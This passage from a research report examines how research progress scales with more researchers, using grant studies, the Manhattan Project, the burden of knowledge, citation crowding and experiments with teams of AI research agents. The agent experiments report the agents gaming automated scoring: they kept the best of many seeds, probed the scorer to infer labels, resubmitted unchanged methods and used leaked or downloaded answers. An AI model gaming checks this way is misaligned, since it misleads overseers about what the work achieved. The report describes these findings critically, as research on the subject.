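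Studies of individual grants have cleaner comparisons but don't show what would happen if every funder spent more. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared scientists whose NIH applications narrowly succeeded with scientists whose applications narrowly failed. A grant of about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional paper over five years, an increase of 7 per cent. Many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere and did similar work, so the result shows how little one funder's decision changes a scientist's output when other funding is available.

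Extra research funding can also go to higher pay instead of more research, as Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist, so when the government suddenly spends more, employers compete for much the same people and pay rises. Using survey data, Goolsbee found that federal research spending significantly raised the earnings of American scientists and engineers, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

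By that estimate, a programme expected to add 100 researchers' worth of work would add between 67 and 77. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies that receive no public money, so some of them cut back. Goolsbee measured how much research labour the extra money adds, but not the later effects on total discoveries or competition for posts. His result also affects estimates of λ. Suppose a field spends 10 per cent more, pay rises by 3 per cent, and progress speeds up by 2 per cent. An estimate based on spending would give an elasticity of 0.2. But the field gained only about 7 per cent more labour, so its elasticity to labour is nearly 0.3. This is another reason to think that estimates based on spending understate the effect of adding researchers, and that budgets are a poor guide to research effort in a boom. Bloom and colleagues adjust for wages, but their adjustment may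 be too small, because the average graduate's pay may rise more slowly than a sought-after specialist's.

### The Manhattan Project

Advocates of a crash programme for AI safety often cite the Manhattan Project. The US Army took it over in mid-1942, and the first atomic bomb test took place on 16 July 1945. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944.

Very few people on the Manhattan Project did research. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) puts the project's cost at about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, took 84 per cent of that, while Los Alamos and other research and development took less than 8 per cent. The project is therefore mainly an example of fast construction.

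A better example of sudden growth in research effort was inside Los Alamos. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the production reactors would begin its chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, the design the laboratory had been counting on. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, abandoned that design in July and reorganised the laboratory in August around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The implosion bomb worked a year later. A large group can evidently move quickly when it has a definite problem, a test that everyone accepts, and priority for materials. The new staff could also build on the work of a small implosion group that had started in 1943.

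An atomic bomb either works or it doesn't, so competition for jobs and publications does not distort the Manhattan Project's result. But there is no comparison to show how long a smaller effort would have taken. The project took three years. If a tenth of the effort would have taken six years, λ was 0.3, and if it would have taken 15 years, λ was 0.7. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. People who make this argument also seldom mention crash programmes that failed, such as the "war on cancer" that President Nixon began in 1971.

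### A range for λ

A defensible range for a whole field is 0.2 to 0.75, with 0.5 as a working value. The low end is the average of the published estimates. The high end is an assumption with some support from Jones and Williams, and from Ekerdt and Wu's work on ability. The working value is a judgment that no single study provides. It is well above 0.2 because inaccurate data, rising pay and the use of patents all tend to make the published estimates too low. A value close to 1 would require almost no duplication, and none of the fitted equations above supports that.

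These figures assume that computing power and other resources grow along with the staff. In the computer vision study, research labour accounted for about two-thirds of the combined elasticity of labour and computing power. If the same proportion held elsewhere, a λ of 0.5 for labour and computing power together would mean a λ of about 0.3 for labour alone.

Safety research could have a λ above the range's midpoint because it has so many directions that hardly anyone has tried. In Scherer's dartboard model with 100 projects, going from 100 researchers to 200 corresponds to a λ of 0.45. With 1,000 projects, the same doubling multiplies the number of covered projects by 1.9, which corresponds to a λ of 0.93. This gain depends on people spreading out, and it would be lost if newcomers all joined the two or three most fashionable projects. Safety is also a small field next to machine learning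 as a whole, so it may be able to double without hiring weaker people. As long as funders pay for new posts, it also doesn't face the fixed number of professorships that held back American mathematics.

The main reason to expect a lower value is a shortage of experienced people to guide newcomers. Suppose that a field of 100 experienced researchers doubles within a year, that each newcomer does half as much as an experienced researcher, and that each takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The field then does the work of 130 people, or fewer if some work is duplicated, so λ for that year is at most 0.38. It would recover as the newcomers learned, provided the field did not immediately double again. A shortage of chips would last longer. If 200 researchers have to share the computing power that 100 used before, each can run half as many experiments, and teams that depend on large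 experiments will spend more time waiting.

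## The burden of knowledge and progress in large fields

A shortage of experienced colleagues does most harm in a field where newcomers have a lot to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that every advance adds to what they have to learn. (He is not the Charles Jones behind the idea production function.) People can inherit a machine or a library but not an education, so each generation of researchers starts from nothing and has more to learn than the last.

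### Longer study or narrower expertise

Newcomers can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research. They can also master a smaller part of the subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, probably the only person in the world who knew how to do it.

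Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. He found birth dates for about 56,000 of the inventors on a public website. To measure specialisation, he checked how often solo inventors switched technical fields from one patent to the next. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, he counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on.

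| Measure | Change over time | Where more knowledge lies behind a patent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | up from 1.73 to 2.33 | more inventors |
| Average age at first patent | up 0.66 years per decade | almost no difference |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field | down about 6 per cent per decade | lower chance |

Team size rose in all 36 of the technology categories that Jones examined. The evidence on age is weaker. Jones found birth dates on the website for only 7.5 per cent of American inventors. All of them owned the rights to at least one of their patents when it was granted, whereas most inventors sign theirs over to an employer. The age trend comes from 6,541 people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35. But it hardly changed when Jones adjusted for ownership and team size, and Nobel laureates show a similar pattern. Over a century, the age at which future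 laureates finished their highest degree rose by about four years, and the age at which they did their prizewinning work rose by about six. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2010) found that innovators who start later do not make up for it by being more productive after early middle age.

Surprisingly, people start inventing at about the same age in every field. Drug patents had 2.9 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.4, yet in both fields people who first patented between the ages of 23 and 33 did so at about 29 or 30. Jones explains this by how people choose fields. If a field takes more study and pays no better, fewer people enter it, and those who do have less competition. Incomes therefore even out across fields, which makes about the same amount of education worthwhile in each, so people in the more demanding fields specialize more narrowly. A difficult area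 of safety research may therefore attract few people, each with narrow expertise, even if they are no older than entrants to other fields.

In Jones's growth model, the burden of knowledge raises the difficulty exponent β in the idea production function by

γ·(δ − 1/ε)

When technology advances by one per cent, the amount to learn grows by δ per cent. Learning one per cent more costs ε per cent more, and a researcher whose expertise is one per cent narrower has γ per cent fewer ideas. Suppose δ is 1, ε is 2 and γ is 0.5. Each one per cent advance then adds one per cent to what there is to learn, but the higher incomes it brings pay for only half a per cent more learning. Researchers therefore cover half a per cent less of their field and have a quarter of a per cent fewer ideas, which adds 0.25 to β.

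Records like those of Bloom and colleagues cannot be used to separate the burden of knowledge from fishing out, because both make research productivity fall as a field advances. Their remedies differ, though, since better teaching lightens the burden of knowledge but cannot bring back easy discoveries. Jones also mentions that a scientific revolution might simplify a subject so much that newcomers have less to learn than their teachers did.

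His model assumes that specialists can form a team without losing time or effort, so it leaves out the meetings that Brooks worried about. It also leaves out ideas that occur only to someone who knows two subjects well. An AI company testing whether its model could break out of a secured computer can split the work between a machine-learning specialist and a security specialist, but someone may need to understand both subjects to realise that the test covers the wrong kind of attack.

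### The release of Soviet mathematics

The trends alone don't show that accumulated knowledge made teams larger, because teams could have grown for other reasons. Cheap communication makes it easier to work with distant colleagues, expensive equipment forces people to share, and laboratories now list as authors people they would once have thanked in a footnote. Equipment can't be the whole explanation, because the share of work done by teams also rose in mathematics, which needs little equipment, from 19 to 57 per cent over the second half of the twentieth century.

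Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, tested this using the collapse of the Soviet Union, which Borjas and Doran had used to study competition between mathematicians. Much of what Soviet mathematicians had discovered reached the West only after 1990. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned from a Soviet colleague that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

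In the working paper *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields of theoretical mathematics in which Soviet researchers had been strongest with the three in which they had been weakest. They used papers from 1970 to 2010 and dropped any with a Soviet author, so new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians cannot explain the result. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the Soviet-strong subfields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the others, an additional rise of 0.15. In a regression, they estimated the additional rise at 8 per cent.

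Authors in the Soviet-strong subfields also became more specialised. The number of topics on which they published fell by 7 per cent relative to authors in the other group. Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern in Japanese journals, although few if any Soviet mathematicians had moved to Japan. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that competition for jobs pushed people to collaborate.

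This is better evidence for Jones's explanation than the long trends, because communication costs and authorship customs had no reason to change in just these subfields after 1990. But the main comparison involves only six subfields, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the study ranked all 33 subfields on a continuous scale. The effect also took about eight years to become clear, which makes sense if students had to train on the new material first, but other causes could have acted in that time.

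The study suggests that the number of projects grows more slowly than the number of people. If each paper needs 8 per cent more authors, and each author spends as much time on it as before, the same staff can write about 7 per cent fewer papers. A larger team is not slower, however, and Diaconis surely benefited from having the Soviet results.

### How fast safety research can train people

AI safety is a young field with a small specialist literature compared with physics or medicine. But a researcher who studies the internals of neural networks needs to know how developers train them, and other safety work requires knowledge of advanced mathematics or computer security. Jones's method of tracing citations would lead from safety papers to most of modern machine learning within a few steps.

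The burden of knowledge depends on where recruits come from. A machine-learning engineer who changes jobs has already done most of the learning, while an undergraduate may need several years. A growing field will probably recruit the engineers first. If it then has to recruit people with less preparation, average training time will rise even if the safety literature doesn't grow.

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, lasts about three months, and many participants continue for several months more. This is long enough for a well-prepared person to complete a supervised project. The programme's length is weak evidence of how long people take to become independent researchers, because MATS selects applicants with strong backgrounds and a supervised project doesn't require them to find a good question alone.

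The number of mentors limits how fast a field can grow, however many people apply. Suppose each experienced researcher trains m newcomers at once, each newcomer needs T years, and nobody leaves. The number of experienced researchers then grows by a factor of (1+m)^(1/T) a year. Here m is an average over all experienced researchers, including those who don't mentor anyone.

| Newcomers per experienced researcher | Growth with one year of training | With two years | With four years |
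|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% a year | 22% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% a year | 41% | 19% |
| 2 | 200% a year | 73% | 32% |

A funder who pays for twice as many positions can double the headcount within a year, but in most of the cases in this table the number of experienced researchers would grow much more slowly. Shortening the training may then do more than raising salaries. With one newcomer per experienced researcher, cutting the training from two years to one raises the limit on growth in experienced researchers from 41 to 100 per cent a year. Recruiting people who need little training has the same effect.

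Mentoring takes comparatively little of each mentor's time. Two hours a week for two years is about 200 hours, or five working weeks, and even a full day a week is only about five months. A newcomer who becomes as productive as the mentor and stays for five years makes up for either amount of time many times over, unless the field needs its answers sooner.

### Attention in large fields

Trained researchers also need other people to notice their results. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined whether getting noticed becomes harder as a field grows. They analyzed 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers, published between 1960 and 2014 and divided into 241 subjects. They defined a field's size as the number of papers published in it in a given year.

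In larger fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent received 8.6 per cent of the citations and the bottom half received 44 per cent. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent received 16.7 per cent and the bottom half a little over 20 per cent. The ranking of leading papers also changed less from year to year. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

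Chu and Evans suggest two causes. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by how it relates to work they already know, so authors tie their papers to well-known ones and avoid ideas that are hard to relate to existing work. New ideas also compete for attention. If everyone reads 100 papers a year, an average paper reaches a tenth of the people in a field that publishes 1,000, but only a thousandth of those in a field that publishes 100,000. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile, where grains dropped one at a time can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but grains dropped quickly cause many small slides that interrupt each other before any spreads far.

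The study also used a "disruption" score. A paper scores above zero if most later papers that cite it do not also cite the works in its reference list, which suggests that it has replaced them. The share of papers scoring above zero was about 49 per cent in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 13 per cent in a field with 100,000. The table shows the share of papers whose scores were in the top 5 per cent overall, and the number of papers that share implies.

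| Papers published in a year | Share that were highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The number in the last column keeps rising, so on these figures a large field produces more disruptive work than a small one. But the first tenfold increase in papers multiplies disruptive work by only 4.1, and the second by only 1.7. These are diminishing returns, which does not mean that adding papers slowed progress. If papers were a fair measure of effort, the elasticity would be about 0.6 for the first increase and 0.2 for the second. Both values fall within the range of published estimates of λ, though a count of papers is too crude a measure of effort to treat them as estimates of λ.

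### Doubts about citations

Some of these patterns could appear even if a field's size had no effect on how people read. For example, the ranking of the top 50 papers would still be steadier in a large field, because chance changes high citation counts by a smaller proportion. A paper that averages ten citations a year may easily get seven or thirteen by luck, which is enough to move it many places. A paper that averages 1,000 will usually stay within about 3 per cent of that.

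The disruption score has a similar problem. If authors cite 50 earlier works where they used to cite 10, anyone who later cites their paper is more likely to cite at least one of those works too. The score then falls, even if the paper is just as original.

People also cite papers for reasons that have little to do with ideas. The most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 has been a 1976 article that describes a quick way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Yet, as Chu and Evans concede, the field is hardly stagnant.

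Fields also get older as they get larger, and an older field may have settled on its central works for good reasons. The *Supplementary Information* to Chu and Evans's article tries to separate the effects of age and size by following each subject over time. In a comparison across all fields, the top-50 correlation rises by about 0.25 for every tenfold increase in papers. When the regression controls for subject and year, it rises by only 0.09, about as much as from 15 years of ageing. This suggests that size still matters, but less than half as much as the simple comparison implies.

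The best evidence that crowding changes behaviour comes from following the same authors over time. In electrical engineering, a tenfold increase in the field's size was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the chance that a citation by the same author went to one of the top 0.1 per cent of papers. New arrivals with different habits can't explain this change, but it may have had causes other than the number of papers.

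How these findings apply to AI safety depends on whether safety researchers write mainly for each other or for machine-learning researchers in general. Artificial intelligence was one of the ten largest subjects in the data, so a safety paper that needs the attention of machine-learning researchers already competes in a very crowded field. Safety researchers who mostly read each other form a much smaller field, in which a new idea can still reach nearly everybody. Doubling the number of researchers in that smaller field would make new ideas only slightly harder to notice, while a hundredfold increase might make them much harder to notice.

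Researchers could test for concentration by tracking the share of citations that goes to the leading safety papers each year and comparing it with the share in other fields of the same size. They would have to include blog posts and company reports, where much safety work first appears and which ordinary citation databases miss. They would also have to distinguish papers cited for a tool that saves other researchers work from papers cited for an untested assumption.

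Some people complain that many new safety groups have brought few new research agendas, which fits Chu and Evans's account. But people were already making this complaint when the field was small, so deference to senior figures may explain the shortage better than an excess of papers does. Funders could counter either cause by judging applicants on a few of their best papers and reserving some money for work not based on the leading agendas. Chu and Evans recommend similar changes for science in general.

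### Whether AI lightens the burden

AI tools could help newcomers learn a field faster and could do work that would otherwise need a specialist. With a capable coding assistant, a theorist may be able to run an experiment without an engineer. Similarly, Ted Hoff, who proposed the architecture of Intel's first microprocessor, would have needed Federico Faggin less if a machine could have designed the chip.

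In Jones's model, a single improvement in teaching has a limited effect. If AI halved the effort needed to learn, then with the values used earlier a researcher would cover 41 per cent more ground and have about 19 per cent more ideas. The burden would then grow as before, unless learning kept getting easier for as long as the field advanced. AI also adds to what there is to learn, because it can produce results faster than people can read them, as it did in mathematics with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

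*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie 2026) models the second kind of help. In the model, a laboratory has one leader, who supplies judgment, and assistants who carry out the work. As AI takes over some of the assistants' tasks, the work gets cheaper and the leader takes on more of it. This creates jobs, but each piece of work needs fewer people. In Fourie's central example, an AI task costs a tenth of what a human one does. By his formula, a leader who starts with four assistants would employ about nine when AI does half of their tasks and about 26 when it does 93 per cent. The number then falls to ten at 99 per cent and to none at 100. If people must always do more than about 7 per cent of the tasks, the team never shrinks.

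In simulations that extend recent trends in AI capability, the peak for fully automatable work comes in early 2027, or in mid-2028 if laboratories take time to adopt the tools. But half of the simulations have no peak if adoption stops somewhere between 80 and 100 per cent of the tasks that AI could do.

It is too early to test the forecast. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers and found that, up to the end of 2025, team sizes had not changed detectably more in computational than in physical work. But in a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, only a fifth regularly used coding agents, and most of the growth in use had come since late December, so papers written with these tools had hardly begun to appear.

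Fourie also cites two 2026 studies relevant to the burden of knowledge. Hosseinioun and colleagues found that AI use in science goes with larger teams, as the model predicts for the early stage. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopt AI publish more and become project leaders earlier. That would help a field short of leaders, but ambitious people may simply be quicker to adopt new tools. The title of Hao's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, suggests a drawback that matters more for safety, where a narrower field could leave whole classes of danger unexamined.

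The most important quantity in Fourie's model for safety research is the supply of judgment, meaning the ability to choose problems and recognise bad results. Even as AI does more of the routine work, a laboratory's output remains proportional to its leader's judgment. A second good leader would double the output if the two did not duplicate each other's work, while another assistant might add almost nothing. But people mostly acquire this judgment as assistants, by running experiments that go wrong and finding out why. Fourie warns that automating the assistants' work could cut off the supply of future leaders. A safety team could reduce this risk by having newcomers run some experiments themselves even when AI would be quicker, although this would lose some of the time the tools were supposed to save.

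## Experiments with teams of AI research agents

Experimenters can give the same problem to one AI research agent, then to four, then to eight. They cannot do this with chemists, because once one group has solved the problem, the others can look up the answer. An AI research agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the test and reads the result. Experimenters can start any number of copies from the same state, erase what they learned and repeat the run, as Trammell proposed. Because the copies are equally able, weaker recruits cannot explain a fall in output per agent. Experimenters can also check the logs to see which agents duplicated work.

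If every agent works for the same number of hours, a team of eight uses eight times the computing power of a single agent. This is like hiring more people for a fixed period. Experimenters can instead fix the total computing budget and divide it among the agents, which tests whether dividing the work wastes any of it. At λ = 0.5, four agents would work twice as fast as one but would each have only a quarter of the time, so together they would make half as much progress.

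### Nine agents on an alignment problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the alignment problem of training a strong AI model when only a weaker one can supervise it. People will face a similar difficulty if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student four billion. In the main test, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

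The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)/(student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 65 per cent has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Each worked in its own sandbox, but they shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

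The comparison favored the agents. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people also only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could fit their methods to the test. Some trained many versions with different random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, although the best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data. Another leading method worked on mathematics but failed on code.

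Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted the larger model's preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of doing so. This one failure is weak evidence about the other methods, but it shows that a method can score well on small models without measurably improving a large one.

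### Do agents spread out?

Wen and colleagues also compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team received a different, deliberately vague research direction, while agents in the other team received none. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. Because the teams were the same size, the gain came from spreading the agents across different directions.

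To measure the spread, Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families of methods, and the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices. The entropy is zero if all nine agents work on the same family, 0.9 bits if six work on one family and three on another, and 3.2 bits if every agent works on a different one. Without directions, the entropy soon collapsed as the agents concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This is worse than Scherer's dartboard, where researchers throw at random instead of aiming at the same part of the board.

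Directions can be too specific, though. In earlier trials, the agents did much worse when they worked from a large pool of detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance. The pool was skewed towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded good failed in practice.

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had a different result. Teams of five agents worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour, and each team had up to 48 hours. The best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

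These agents also converged. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique, and on power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Yet the scores kept rising, and teams that explored more widely did no better. Starting each of the five agents from a different human-written idea did not help either.

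Convergence probably does harm only when the popular approach is poor. Most published methods for weak-to-strong supervision scored about 0.2, so agents that stayed close to them had little to gain. For well-known faults such as sycophancy, the literature already contains methods that work, and the agents began by reading a shared survey of it. On two of the faults, they also switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. The results may also differ because Wen and colleagues assigned broad areas, while Chen and colleagues assigned specific proposals, the kind of guidance that had already failed in the earlier trials. Neither study separates these explanations.

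Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents made about 150 attempts per fault, or about 30 in a row for each agent, and the study reports the best of them. The 30 human ideas were parallel trials without any serial work, so the result may reflect the value of iteration as much as the agents' ability.

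The same study had more success at production scale. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways to train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours they closed 65 per cent of the model's safety gap, as scored by an automated audit of the ten faults. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released version, closed 72 per cent.

### Thousands of agents

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment can't test this because they didn't vary the number of agents. The nine agents shared 800 hours, or about 89 each. A training run took up to two hours, so each agent could complete more than 40 in a row and learn from every one. If 800 agents had shared those hours, each would have had one hour, and many would not have finished a run. In six hours, a thousand agents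 could try thousands of ideas, but each idea could go through only about three rounds of two-hour runs.

The agents would also need enough different things to try. Spreading 2,000 agents evenly over eleven families of methods would put about 180 on each, and even nine agents tried similar methods when they weren't given directions. The claim is more plausible for problems that one good guess among many could solve than for those where each improvement builds on the last.

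### What each additional agent adds

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents in *AIRA2*. They tested the agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions and scored each result by its percentile on the human leaderboard. Each agent had its own graphics processor (GPU). The agents took solutions from a shared pool, changed or combined them, and put the results back.

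| Agents | Percentile after 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

After 24 hours, the second, third and fourth agents had added an average of 4.8 points each, and the next four had added 0.15 each. After 72 hours, those last four had added nothing. The standard errors are between three and four points, so a small gain from the last four could have gone unnoticed.

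Percentiles also get harder to gain near the top, so comparing times is better. Four agents took three hours to reach the score that one agent reached in 24, so they were eight times as fast and used half the total computing power. λ was therefore above 1 over this range, which none of the theoretical models in this report predicts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a lone agent gets stuck improving one mediocre solution, while a team keeps pursuing several alternatives. Going from four agents to eight saved hardly any time at the 24-hour mark.

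They summarise their results in a formula for the percentile P that N agents reach after t hours:

P = 100·g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973·log(2.631t + 1)·log(4.854N + 1)

With logarithms to base 10, the formula gives scores after 72 hours of 63.0 for one agent, 69.6 for two, 74.4 for four and 78.0 for eight. The second agent therefore adds 6.6 points, the third and fourth add 2.4 each, and the next four add 0.9 each. The formula fits all the results closely (R² = 0.98), but its form makes scores approach 100 as the number of agents grows. At 72 hours, it is two points too low for four agents and two points too high for eight, so returns may flatten sooner than it implies.

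The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between more agents and longer runs. A budget of 72 GPU-hours should go to six agents for 12 hours each. If the budget doubles, the team should have about 1.4 times as many agents, each working about 1.4 times as long. For 576 GPU-hours, the recommendation is 18 agents for 32 hours each, but the largest team in the experiment had fewer than half that many agents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that the rule is specific to their system.

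*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) held total spending constant. Four separate agents, each with a quarter of the money, beat a single agent by 21 per cent on a programming contest and by 10 per cent on a second puzzle. When the task was to speed up code for a simulated processor, their code took 14 per cent fewer clock cycles than the single agent's. They did no better than the single agent at training a small language model. Dividing the work did not worsen the results on any of these tasks, so λ again seems to be at least 1 for small teams, provided the four agents run at the same time.

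However, much of this advantage comes from a weakness of the single agent. As its record of past attempts grew, it made smaller changes and used less reasoning. On the processor task, single agents spent two-thirds of their money on turns that produced no new code, nearly always because they had decided no further progress was possible. One declared 1,710 cycles to be the practical limit, although a team in the same study reached 1,077.

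Tan and colleagues found that stalled agents recovered if they discarded everything except the best solution and started afresh. They tested this on the programming contest, where each stalled agent made 30 more proposals.

| Agents | Gain if they carried on | Gain after a fresh start | Cost of the fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| 4, working separately | 1.9% | 7.0% | $13.97 |
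| 4, reading each other's solutions | 1.4% | 9.2% | $15.32 |

After a fresh start, a communicating team of four gained about twice as much as one agent, at more than four times the cost. If the gain is treated as progress, λ would be about 0.5. But there were only three runs of each kind, and they varied so much that any value from 0 to 1 is plausible. The team had also started from a better solution. Still, the more-than-proportional gain disappears once the single agent no longer gets stuck.

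In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) avoid this weakness by giving every agent a short, fresh briefing before each attempt. They varied the number of agents from one to 15 but kept the total number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) the same. The table shows the results for the same processor task and for a group of four large programming projects.

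| Agents | Hours on the processor task | Final clock cycles | Average hours per programming project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1,109 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 1,112 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 1,113 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 1,107 | 8.5 |

On the processor task, all four teams ended with almost the same result, so their speeds can be compared directly by the hours they took. Fifteen agents were 6.6 times as fast as one, which implies a λ of 0.70. λ was 0.84 between one agent and three, 0.89 between three and seven, and only 0.28 between seven and 15. These figures are rough because most come from single runs, but this experiment comes closer to measuring λ than any other here.

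Larger teams looked much worse partway through the token budget. After a quarter of the tokens, the lone agent was down to 1,151 cycles, while the team of 15 was still at 1,325. But the lone agent had taken 27.5 hours to use that quarter, and the team of 15 finished its entire budget in 14.8 hours. A laboratory short of money might prefer the single agent at that stage, but one short of time should clearly prefer the team.

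Results on the programming projects were less consistent. On one project, translating Dart code into Haskell, teams of one, three, seven and 15 agents had final scores of 14.8, 45.2, 18.1 and 38.1. This variation is probably mostly luck, because each score comes from one run. The team of 15 was not the best on any of the four projects.

### Sharing results and assigning work

Zhang and colleagues used a separate agent, the Advisor, to stop workers repeating each other's work. It read a summary of all the results and assigned each worker a different experiment. When they removed the assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature. Progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 11 and 46 per cent in two tests on the processor task, and by 84 and 53 per cent in two tests on a programming project.

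The Advisor used at most about half a per cent of the tokens. Because each worker dealt only with the Advisor, the team avoided most of the communication overhead that Brooks described. Voluntary coordination worked less well in a rival system that Zhang and colleagues examined, where one agent posted a note to claim a feature and another agent built the same feature anyway.

It is less clear how much agents should see of each other's work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran eight agents with no shared pool. The agents stopped improving within about nine hours and ended at the 65th percentile, barely above the 63.5 reached by a single agent with its own pool. But they also forgot their own earlier attempts after each submission, so the comparison overstates the harm from isolation. In the study by Chen and colleagues, removing the shared forum cut the score on sycophancy from 23.3 to 17.1 per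 cent. These scores come from single runs, and the intact system scored 29.4 per cent in another comparison in the study, so the six-point difference could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite problem when every worker could read the full record and everyone's current code. A run on the processor task with this setup ended at 1,336 cycles instead of about 1,112 (fewer is better). Too much information seems to distract agents from their own experiments.

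*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising four agents that were trying to speed up code for graphics processors. The agents worked independently, shared what they learned, or shared it and had specialised roles. Seven combinations of task and model produced working code. Sharing alone beat independent work in five of these but made the code 13 and 31 per cent slower in the other two, both with the weaker of the two models. Sharing with roles produced the fastest code in all seven, beating independent work by 2 to 28 per cent. Each arrangement was run only once per combination. The team always had four agents, so the study does not measure the effect of adding more.

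### Open-ended research

All these tasks are outcome-gradable, meaning that a computer can score the result. Agents can therefore try many things with little effort and keep whatever works, and this kind of research should be the easiest to divide. Automatic scoring also rewards cheating. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In a separate test by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, agents beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks, but five of those wins relied on leaked answers or other unfair advantages. In one case, an agent had downloaded the answers. A larger team makes more attempts, so it is also more likely to find a flaw in the scoring.

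The agents in each team were usually copies of one model. Trammell expects copies to share biases and communicate easily, so their returns could fall faster or more slowly than those of a human team. Most runs also lasted less than a week, so they cannot show what happens when a field uses up its easy results over several years.

Reliability matters too. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-5, a model now more than a year old, to improve on the baseline methods from five recent research papers. It succeeded in one of 15 runs, and in that run it beat the original paper's solution. All 12 runs on the other four tasks failed, so repeated attempts may help a lot on the task where the agent succeeded and not at all on the others. If every run instead had a one in 15 chance of success, ten runs would have about an even chance of producing at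 least one success.

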